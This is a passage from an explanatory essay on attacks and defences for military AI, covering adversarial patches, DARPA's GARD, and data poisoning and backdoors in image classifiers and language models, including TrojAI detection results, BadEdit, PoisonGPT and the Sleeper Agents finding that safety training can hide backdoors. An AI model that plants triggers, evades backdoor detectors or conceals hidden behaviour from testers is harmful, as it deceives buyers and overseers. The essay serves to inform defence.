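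Making the classifier more consistent would not help much. Even if it gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same answer, the defender could be 99.9 percent confident that $p$ exceeds 0.9999, but $R$ would still be only about 1.9. Keeping $p$ at 0.9 and raising the noise instead would require a $\sigma$ of about 34, which would completely obscure the picture. The model might still classify a patched image correctly, but the proof does not guarantee this.

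### Why published defences fell

Most defences come without a proof that they work, so confidence in them depends on how hard somebody tried to break them. Their designers often did not try very hard. They ran existing attacks against the new defence and reported that the attacks failed.

An attack can fail even when the model isn't robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though misleading images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation, compute the gradient through that, and test the resulting image on the real system. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Attacks designed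 for a particular defence are called adaptive.

AI-Guardian, a defence that relied on a secret mask and pattern, had passed peer review at a leading security conference. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports an attack that cut the accuracy of its official models to 0 percent and produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 92 percent of the time. The attack could change each pixel value by up to a quarter of its range, about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, so the changes may not have been subtle. But the paper still calls the defence "obviously insecure" because its evaluation had skipped items on a published checklist, including averaging over randomness. It also notes that prestigious conferences had accepted similarly broken defences before.

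A fair test of a defence starts from a stated threat model and assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The attack has to target the whole defended system, including any filter in front of the model. Testers can also check the attack itself by removing the limit on how much it can change the image. The attacker can then replace the image outright, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its results at smaller limits are weak evidence that the defence works.

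RobustBench normally excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It tests the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, some of which use gradients while others only query the model. Designers could in time tune their defences to AutoAttack, so the site also invites adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each model.

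Thorough testing takes a lot of computing, because making a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network. To reduce this, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images, which raised its accuracy figures about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

### Removing patches

A patch covers only one area of an image, so a defender can try to find it and blank it out before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 such defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted these onto photographs of people to produce 94,000 images.

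The table shows the average precision with which the detectors found people, for seven of the defences. The third column gives the worst result for any combination of attack and detector when the patches targeted only the detector. The last column describes what happened when the attacker also targeted the defence.

| Defence | Average | Worst | Against an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | – | – |
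| NutNet (compares the image with a model of normal ones) | 76.5% | 55.8% | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD (separates patches from the scene by meaning) | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard (detects patches) | 75.9% | 46.9% | Affected |
| LGS (smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes) | 71.6% | 29.6% | Easily bypassed with a smoother patch |
| SAC (outlines patches) | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
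| Jedi (looks for areas of high disorder) | 58.9% | 19.0% | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender (uses a random image generator) | 56.2% | 12.0% | Relatively robust |

The best filters recovered a great deal, but only against attackers who had not prepared for them. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the complex model inside it, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain, and DIFFender's to its randomness. Both are obstacles to computing an attack, a kind of protection that RobustBench questions, and a more persistent attacker might overcome them. Jedi has a sounder reason to hold up, because it looks for a property that patches apparently need in order to work, so an attacker who suppresses the property weakens the patch. However, Jedi was one of the less effective filters even against unprepared attackers.

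PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image. A camera recording 30 frames a second would produce 900 frames in that time. NutNet was among the fastest defences.

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames of them with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and under five levels of light. As the camera moved back, the attacks weakened and average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent. The defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, with precision 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles. They did better in bright light. Most filters that had worked on edited images also worked on photographs, except PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image.

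This is better evidence than edited images alone, but the test of photographed patches was separate from the test of adaptive ones. The test of photographed patches also involved people at 9 metres or less, so it provides little evidence about vehicles filmed from a drone.

Most of the filters missed natural-looking patches, with patterns such as a dog's face. SAC changed the detectors' average precision by less than 0.2 points against two such designs. However, those patches were weak attacks, leaving precision above 70 percent even with no defence. An attacker seems to have to choose between fooling the detector and evading the filter.

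Filters also depend on having been trained on similar patches, as Van Etten suspected of his patch detector. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, its precision against a design missing from that collection rose from 4 to 71 percent. Adyolo, another filter, improved only from 18 to 22 percent against the same design. An armed force could not count on a broad collection to prepare every filter for an enemy's new design.

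Noise from a poor camera may help the attacker. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested classifiers on patched images with and without random specks. ResNet-50, a common network, got 83 percent of clean images right, 61 percent with a patch and 12 percent with a patch and specks. Their comparison lacks a figure for specks alone, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the patch. But the patches also succeeded more often, in 30 percent of cases with specks and 7 percent without. Two vision transformers, a newer type of network, kept more than 60 percent accuracy with both a patch and specks. The patches targeted three older networks, though, and one designed for a transformer might do more damage.

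Some patch defences come with a proof of robustness, but the proof holds only up to a size and number of patches that the defender assumes, and an enemy can exceed either limit. Zheng and colleagues tested two such defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against a single patch on a YOLOv3 detector, average precision was about 69 percent with either one, 32 percent with no defence and 87 percent with the best filters. ObjectSeeker works through the possible positions of a patch, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

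### The GARD programme

The largest documented military effort to improve on this record is GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) announced in February 2019. Hava Siegelmann, its first manager, wanted defences that would hold against many kinds of attack, since earlier defences had failed outside the cases they were designed for. The programme was to develop a theory of what makes a model defensible, build defences based on that theory, and create a testbed to measure them in realistic scenarios.

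DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month programme in three phases. The teams would start with single sensors, move on to several sensors of one kind, and finish with mixed sensors and defences that adapt during use. They would work on images and at least one of sound and video. GARD was basic research, so it excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets.

DARPA also told the teams to rely on published attacks rather than develop new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the need for adaptive testing, because nobody has yet published an attack on a new defence. The evaluators could adapt published attacks to their scenarios, which may have eased the problem.

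Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the defence teams, on a contract that Intel (2020) described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The evaluation tools came from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research, according to DARPA (2021), which released them to the public that December:

- Armory is a test platform that runs a defence against known attacks in fixed scenarios, so that others can repeat the result.
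- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a programming library of attacks and defences, and Armory draws heavily on it. IBM had started it in 2018, before GARD, according to VentureBeat.
- APRICOT is a set of about 1,000 images for testing defences against physical patches.
- Google's self-study repository contains "test dummies", deliberately broken defences on which researchers can practise finding faults.

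DARPA set numerical goals. Let $N$ be a model's accuracy with no attack and no defence, $P$ its accuracy under attack without a defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. The two measures were

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

DFOM (defence figure of merit) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. DIBD (defence improvement over baseline defence) compares that recovery with that of the existing defence. For images, the DFOM goals were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 in successive phases, and the DIBD goals were 1.3, 2 and 3. For sound and video, the final DIBD goal was 100.

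Published baseline results show how ambitious this was. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021), a detector for overhead images had an average precision of 0.284. A patch of 75 by 75 pixels cut it to 0.071, and a simple existing defence raised it to 0.094. The simple defence therefore scores

$$\frac{0.094-0.071}{0.284-0.071}\approx 0.11$$

on DFOM. A new defence would have needed a precision above 0.273 under attack to meet the final goal. The simple defence also had a cost of its own, since it lowered precision on unattacked images to 0.232.

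Other baselines did no better. The strongest attack in Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* succeeded 99 percent of the time with or without the defence. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, one attack raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 0.11 to 1.03, and to 1.01 with the defence. (The rate can exceed 1 because the recogniser may add words that nobody said.)

These figures describe the starting point, not what GARD's teams achieved. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no scores against the programme's goals, which makes Turek's claim hard to assess.

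The cost of GARD is only partly public. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending. One year's request gives little idea of the total.

GARD's clearest legacy is its software. DARPA handed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM built an extension of the Toolbox under that office's testing programme, JATIC, for military uses such as drones and surveillance. The extension's documentation, HEART, describes a curated subset of the Toolbox that works with JATIC's other test tools and has an interface for people who write little code. The Linux Foundation's AI and data arm maintains the original Toolbox, which anyone can use.

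Armory's status is less clear. Ecosyste.ms' *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed* reproduces a notice from the original code repository that reserves that version for GARD's own teams. Its developers had not updated that version for more than two years. Pentagon testers evidently have GARD's tools in some form, but this does not show that any fielded detector has become harder to fool.

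### Several sensors, several frames and a human check

Bruce Draper, who succeeded Siegelmann as GARD's manager, told Communications of the ACM that there may be "no silver bullet" and that the aim was at least to make models very difficult to deceive. One approach GARD planned to test was comparing data from several sensors with each other and with what is known about the world.

How much a second sensor helps depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. Suppose paint makes a camera miss 80 percent of tanks, while a radar misses 20 percent regardless of the paint, and the misses are independent. If one detection is enough to raise an alarm, the system misses 16 percent of the tanks. If both sensors must agree, it misses 84 percent. The first rule misses fewer tanks, but it also passes on every false alarm from either sensor, and an enemy can trigger it with a decoy that fools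 just one.

The benefit shrinks if the attacker can influence both sensors. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* include an attack on a detector that combined colour images with depth measurements in simulated scenes. The attack altered both, reducing average precision from 0.90 to 0.50 and increasing false detections from 1 per image to more than 22. With image compression as a simple defence, precision under attack was 0.57. The test used only 20 items, and depth data is much easier to alter in a simulator than on a battlefield.

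Tracking an object over time offers another check. A detector that missed a vehicle in 75 percent of frames at random would miss it in all of 30 consecutive frames about once in 5,600 attempts. But a patch designed to work from many angles causes the same error in frame after frame. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a patch cut a single-object tracker's success rate from 0.54 to 0.16.

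In a related test with several objects, Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, the score for finding objects fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while the score for linking them from frame to frame fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. The tracker could still link detections, but it had far fewer to link. Tracking should therefore help more against a patch that works intermittently than against one that works throughout.

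People are a useful check on models because the two are fooled by different things. Communications of the ACM reports Siegelmann's example of a vision system that mistook a tank covered in small pictures of cows for a herd. An operator looking at the same image would see a tank.

The operator has to look at the picture, though, and software that selects which frames people see may never show it, as Adhikari and colleagues pointed out. An armed force could also show analysts a random sample of the frames in which the detector found nothing. If a vehicle the detector missed was in view for 10 seconds at 30 frames a second, a 1 percent sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. But analysts would have to study more than 1,000 frames for every hour of footage, and recognise the vehicle when it appeared.

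## Corrupting the training data or the model itself

The defences described so far are for models trained on untampered data. An enemy who can reach the data or the finished model can build in errors before the model is used. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The most worrying result is a backdoor (or trojan), which has no effect until its trigger appears in the input.

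### How a backdoor forms

*TrojAI*, a web page about a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives the example of a model that classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker wants the model to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

The attacker first makes poisoned examples by adding the patch to photographs of soldiers and labelling them "civilian". They then mix these into the training data among thousands of correctly labelled photographs.

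Training then ties the patch to the label. A linear model with two inputs shows how. Let $u$ be 1 if the person wears fatigues and 0 if not, let $p$ be 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not, and let the score for "soldier" be

$$s=8u-4+wp$$

The weight $w$ starts at zero, so a person in fatigues scores 4, which the logistic formula turns into a 98 percent chance of being a soldier. After each example, the training program changes $w$ by

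$$\Delta w=\eta\,(y-\hat y)\,p$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $y$ is 1 for the label "soldier" and 0 for "civilian", and $\hat y$ is the model's current probability of "soldier". On a poisoned photograph, $y-\hat y$ is about −0.98, so $w$ falls. Once $w$ reaches −8, a soldier with the patch scores −4, and the model's probability of "soldier" is 2 percent.

A photograph without the patch has $p=0$ and leaves $w$ where it was. Honest data therefore don't correct the false lesson, however many there are. (The poisoned photographs also pull on the weight for fatigues, but the far more numerous honest ones pull it back.)

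The developers next test the model on photographs they held back from training. If nobody in them wears the patch, the model does about as well as one that hasn't been tampered with, and it goes into service. The enemy's soldiers then sew on the patch. IARPA points out that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the backdoor would fire by accident and make users suspicious. The trigger also has to be something the enemy can control in the field.

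Attackers can make triggers more selective than this. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on IARPA's programme, describes how the programme's testers did so. They put a trigger on one class of object with a wrong label and on other classes with the right labels, so that the model learned to react to the trigger only on the first class. Some triggers worked only in one position or one colour, and others were a tint over the whole picture. In an object detector, a trigger could delete a single bounding box, so that the detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with the patch.

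One of their triggers was a manoeuvre in which other objects moved alongside or behind a simulated vehicle in a set formation. The vehicle had learned to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle, using readings like those of a laser rangefinder, but the manoeuvre made it steer towards the obstacle instead. An enemy could set off a backdoor like that without touching the vehicle or its sensors.

### Four ways to plant one

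The patch example uses wrongly labelled data. Its weakness is that a person who looks at the poisoned photographs can see soldiers labelled as civilians.

Poisoning with correctly labelled examples avoids this. The attacker adds photographs of real civilians wearing the patch, and the model may still learn that the patch means "civilian". Each photograph changes the model less, though. In the linear example, the model already gives a person without fatigues only a 2 percent chance of being a soldier, so $y-\hat y$ is about −0.02, and $w$ moves roughly a fiftieth as far as it does for a wrongly labelled soldier. The attacker therefore needs more photographs, or ones on which the model's error is larger.

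TrojAI's testers used this method on malware detectors. One set of detectors judged PDF files by 135 numerical properties, such as the page count. The testers picked 3 to 30 of the properties that most influenced a clean detector, set them to specific values in some harmless files, and left those files labelled "harmless". They kept only altered files that could exist as real PDFs. Because every label was still correct, checking the labels would not have revealed the tampering.

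An intruder with access to a model's finished parameters can corrupt it without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that treats one of a language model's middle layers as a lookup table. The first part of the layer computes a key from the words it receives, and the second part retrieves the value stored under that key. BadEdit finds the key that a trigger word produces and changes the value stored under it. On models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, it needed 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many tests the backdoor worked nearly every time, and the models lost almost none of their ordinary performance. Later work replaced the trigger word with a topic, so that any text about computer science, for instance, could activate the backdoor.

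The last route is a compromised pretrained model. The first published backdoors in image classifiers survived fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a downloaded model further on new examples. An attacker could download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name, as researchers demonstrated with a language model they named PoisonGPT. Attackers can also corrupt public datasets in a similar way. Many large datasets consist of files on servers with many different owners, and an attacker can buy a domain when its registration lapses and serve altered files to anyone who downloads the dataset.

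There is little sign that anyone has corrupted training data or models in a real attack. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks. Others have found malicious models there, but these carried ordinary harmful code rather than hidden triggers. These findings are only modestly reassuring, because they depend on how well the detectors work, and a state that had planted a backdoor in a military model would have no reason to use it before a war.

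### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker poisoning a language model controlled a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 percent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Poisoning 0.1 percent of that would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below, so an attack might seem impractical.

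In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

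Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 documents it worked on every size of model, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

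The linear example suggests why. If only examples that contain the trigger change its weight, how far the weight moves depends on the number of those examples, and the amount of other text has little effect. Real networks differ because the same parameters serve many purposes and clean training can weaken a backdoor. In a second experiment, a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German gradually weakened over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text.

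The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

These experiments leave out several things an attacker would need. In the models trained from scratch, the backdoor produced only gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complicated behaviour takes more documents, or whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are likely to have. The team also put the documents into the training data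 themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters.

Even so, the result removes one source of comfort for armed forces that buy commercial language models, namely that a bigger training set dilutes the poison. It concerns language models, and says little directly about a drone's detector, whose much smaller training set raises other problems. (A planted document can also carry instructions that a finished model reads and obeys, which is a separate attack.)

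### Backdoors that no test can find

An attacker can, in principle, hide a backdoor from every practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves two versions of this result.

The first uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. An attacker can alter any model so that it checks whether small details of its input form a valid signature and, if they do, gives the attacker's answer. Testers who can only submit inputs and observe outputs can't distinguish the altered model from the original, because they would have to forge a signature to see a difference.

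Testers who can read the parameters might still notice the signature check. The second result is a backdoor that nobody can detect efficiently, even with full access to the model and its training data. It works only for certain algorithms, which pass the input through random transformations and then train a simpler model on the output. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This is a concrete reason for NIST to include the random number generator among the things an attacker might corrupt.

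Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The second result has not been extended here to the large neural networks in common use. Neither result implies that ordinary backdoors, such as the soldier's patch, are impossible to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison labels has less power, because the training procedure has to learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggers. On this argument, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor never formed.

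Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was chosen to make the rule cryptographically hard.

However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a buyer who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no such examples. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or design the poisoned inputs around the secret key. Experiments are therefore needed to show how often a buyer can find a backdoor in practice.

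### IARPA's TrojAI programme

TrojAI was the largest public attempt to find out. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover more types of model and the removal of backdoors. The main contractors were Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, working with several universities. IARPA's page on the programme does not list a budget.

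NIST and three other laboratories ran the tests, which simulated a buyer who receives a finished model without having supervised its training. Over the programme they built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round they released some models for practice and kept others secret. Teams sent NIST their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on the secret models without a network connection. The teams could not inspect those models by hand, so the scores measured only the software's performance.

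NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard that was also open to teams outside the programme. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours and adjust their detectors to raise their scores. The testers therefore kept a further set of models to measure how far a detector had been fitted to one particular test. They also made later rounds harder by releasing fewer practice models, in some cases just one clean model and one with a backdoor.

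Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more participation from outside researchers. They also claim that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. The datasets remain public, so others can test new detectors on the same models.

The main score eventually became the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.0.

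A detector with a high AUC can still give a buyer mostly false alarms, because backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice than in TrojAI's tests. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models have backdoors, 450 of its 500 alarms are correct. If only 10 do, 9 of its 108 alarms are correct.

### Looking for traces in the weights

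Detectors based on weight analysis examine a model's parameters without running it. A typical one works as follows:

1. Collect many models of the same kind, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Summarise each layer of each model with statistics, such as the average weight, the largest weight and the spread.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these statistics.
4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

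This can work partly because a trigger tends to leave a trace in the last layer of many image classifiers. That layer has a row of weights for each class, and it computes the class's score by multiplying the row by a list of features, none of which is negative. A trigger that makes the classifier label every image "civilian" must outweigh whatever other features the image contains, so the "civilian" row tends to collect an unusual amount of positive weight. A program can add up each row and check whether one total stands out.

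Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's version examined all the models in one malware round in about ten minutes and scored 0.99. But weight analysis depends heavily on practice models that resemble the suspect model. Another version compared each model with a clean reference model and looked for the individual weights that best separated the two groups. It scored 0.96 in an object detection round from August 2022, which used two network designs and one dataset. When the testers used three designs and several datasets in February 2023, none of this version's seven configurations scored above 0.56.

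Networks trained from scratch are a further obstacle, because two of them can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so weights in the same position can have different roles. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helped a good deal, raising the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic sign classifiers.

Backdoors are harder to detect in larger networks. A network with more capacity than its task requires can encode a backdoor through many tiny changes. ICSI's detector became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held constant.

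### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. The defender looks for the smallest pattern that would produce a given mistake, much as an attacker designs an adversarial patch. For the soldier classifier, the search might be

$$\min_{m,q}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot q),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j$$

The images $x_i$ are clean photographs of soldiers and $t$ is the label "civilian". The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines where the pattern $q$ covers the photograph, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model label soldiers as civilians, and the second keeps the pattern small. The defender repeats the search for every possible wrong label and compares the sizes of the patterns. In a clean model, the pattern might have to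 cover most of the fatigues to change the label. If a pattern the size of a badge is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

The main difficulty is the number of searches. With ten classes there are 90 pairs of a true and a false label, and in an object detector the pattern can also go in many places. For one object detection round, the team from Purdue University estimated that existing methods would need an average of 50 hours per model, while the testers allowed ten minutes. The team's detector, ODSCAN, began with a rough search on the most likely pairs, then refined only the promising ones. It finished in a few hundred seconds.

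The table gives the best AUC reported for each approach in selected rounds, following the final report's own grouping of methods.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
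| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion did much better in the varied object detection round, which is probably the closest to a military buyer's situation. The method doesn't need a large collection of similar models, and it can show the buyer a suspected trigger instead of just a probability. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme. But both approaches did similarly badly in the botnet round, and methods that worked for one kind of model generally needed considerable reworking for another. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and don't indicate a detector's general quality.

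An attacker who knows about these detectors can also prepare for them. One TrojAI team found that whether gradients lead a search towards the trigger depends on how sharply the model's output changes around triggered inputs. The team then designed a way of training backdoors, called GRASP, that alters this property. Its backdoors evaded gradient-based trigger inversion without becoming less effective. As with defences against evasion, detectors' scores against unprepared attackers are therefore an upper estimate of their performance.

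### The perfect score on language models

Text is harder to search for triggers than images because there is nothing halfway between two words. Purdue's detectors for smaller text models therefore treated an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. They used gradients to adjust the weights, then looked for the words with the largest weights.

In a model that generates text, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the response it should produce. Purdue's detector for these models, BAIT, searches for the response. It appends each word in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that word, and records which words the model then gives a high probability. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but in a backdoored model the first word of the attacker's sentence tends to bring out the rest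 whatever the prompt, because training has strongly associated those words. BAIT raises an alarm if it finds a sequence whose average probability stays high from word to word.

BAIT scored 1.00 in the round of April 2024, as did an SRI detector that looked for unusually well-memorised text. The secret test set contained only 12 models, and a detector that misjudges one model in ten would still have a 28 percent chance of getting them all right, so the perfect score does not rule out a substantial error rate. BAIT's developers also tested it on a larger collection of 125 models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves, and reported an average AUC of 0.98.

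The testers said the backdoors in that round were also easy to find. Each paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had trained on it would complete the phrase as soon as it saw the first word. For later models, the testers used a backdoor that made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The wording of the advertisement changed each time, which made the backdoor harder to detect by looking for one fixed sentence.

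Detectors with a perfect score in the April 2024 round reportedly did worse on weaker backdoors, which fire on only some of the inputs that contain the trigger. In the worst case, they did little better than chance. That would fit the way BAIT works, since a model that produces the attacker's sentence less reliably also gives the words in that sentence a lower probability. An enemy might accept a less reliable backdoor because testers would be less likely to find it, and a trigger that hides a vehicle half the time is still useful.

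Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis in their summary. They say traditional detection is infeasible because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers are so subtle.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some models have weaknesses that behave like backdoors although no one planted them. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data. For example, if all of a classifier's training photographs of soldiers came from forests, it might rely on the forest background and call a soldier in a city street a civilian. An enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it just like a planted trigger.

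Natural trojans were a major source of false alarms, since trigger inversion finds any small pattern that causes a consistent mistake. In object detection, Purdue's team found that clean models often had patches that worked more than half the time, while the team's reconstructions of real triggers sometimes worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so the two ranges overlapped.

The same team developed a filter called Ex-Ray for this problem. It uses clean images to work out which internal features distinguish two classes, such as soldiers and civilians, then checks which features a suspected trigger acts on. If the two sets of features are largely the same, the trigger probably exploits a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41 percent.

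TrojAI's testers made their models as accurate as they could and hardened them against adversarial examples, so that a planted backdoor would stand out from ordinary mistakes. They set aside thousands of models, some because they weren't accurate enough. This preparation was sensible for measuring detectors, but models from ordinary suppliers haven't had it, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on them.

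A model that labels soldiers as civilians whenever they wear a certain patch is unfit for use whether an enemy or a careless data collector caused the flaw, so the distinction may not matter much to a buyer. It matters more to an investigator, who wants to know if there is an intruder in the supply chain.

### Why removal remains unsolved

A buyer who finds a backdoor could discard the model, but a large model may be too expensive to replace. TrojAI therefore ran rounds in which teams tried to repair models. The score, called fidelity, was

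$$\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the backdoor's success rates before and after the repair, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure the model's ordinary ability. For language models, the testers used results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as the measure of ability. A repair that halves the backdoor's success rate and costs no ability scores 0.5. A repair that eliminates the backdoor but also halves the model's ability gets the same score.

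In the language-model round of October 2024, which had 21 test models, the best fidelity in the published results was 0.52, not far above the 0.45 scored by an entry under the name of NIST's own example software.

Results on smaller models were sometimes much better. Purdue's team reconstructed triggers in text classifiers and used them to retrain the classifiers, which cut the backdoors' success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. This method depends on finding the trigger first. TrojAI's image classifiers could contain up to four triggers, and a defender who finds one cannot tell whether there are others.

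Further training without knowledge of the trigger can fail or even backfire. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a study which found that standard safety training didn't remove backdoors deliberately planted in language models. Training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers. The final report concludes that repairs can reduce the threat, but that defenders can't be certain a model is clean.

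Repair usually lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, even if the model had no backdoor. A force that repaired every model as a precaution would therefore lose some performance on all of them to protect against a threat present in few.

### What TrojAI left untested

TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters. Its testers trained image classifiers from scratch where they could, but added backdoors to language models only by fine-tuning, because training even a small one from scratch was too expensive. Souly and colleagues poisoned language models of up to 13 billion parameters during their initial training, but did not test detectors on them. Neither project therefore tested whether anyone can find a backdoor that has been in a large language model since the start of its training, which is what a military buyer of a commercial model would most want to know.

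TrojAI's tests also left out several kinds of trigger and model. The text triggers were words or short phrases, and the testers did not try triggers that depend on the style of a whole passage. They left out backdoors in a network's design, reasoning that a buyer can compare the design with published ones. IARPA's page mentions audio among the possible targets, but the programme's list of datasets has no audio round. TrojAI worked only briefly on groups of cooperating agents. It also explored only to a limited extent how to find poisoned examples in training data. A force that trains its own drone detector could use such methods before any backdoor forms.

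## Manipulating language models and software agents in military use

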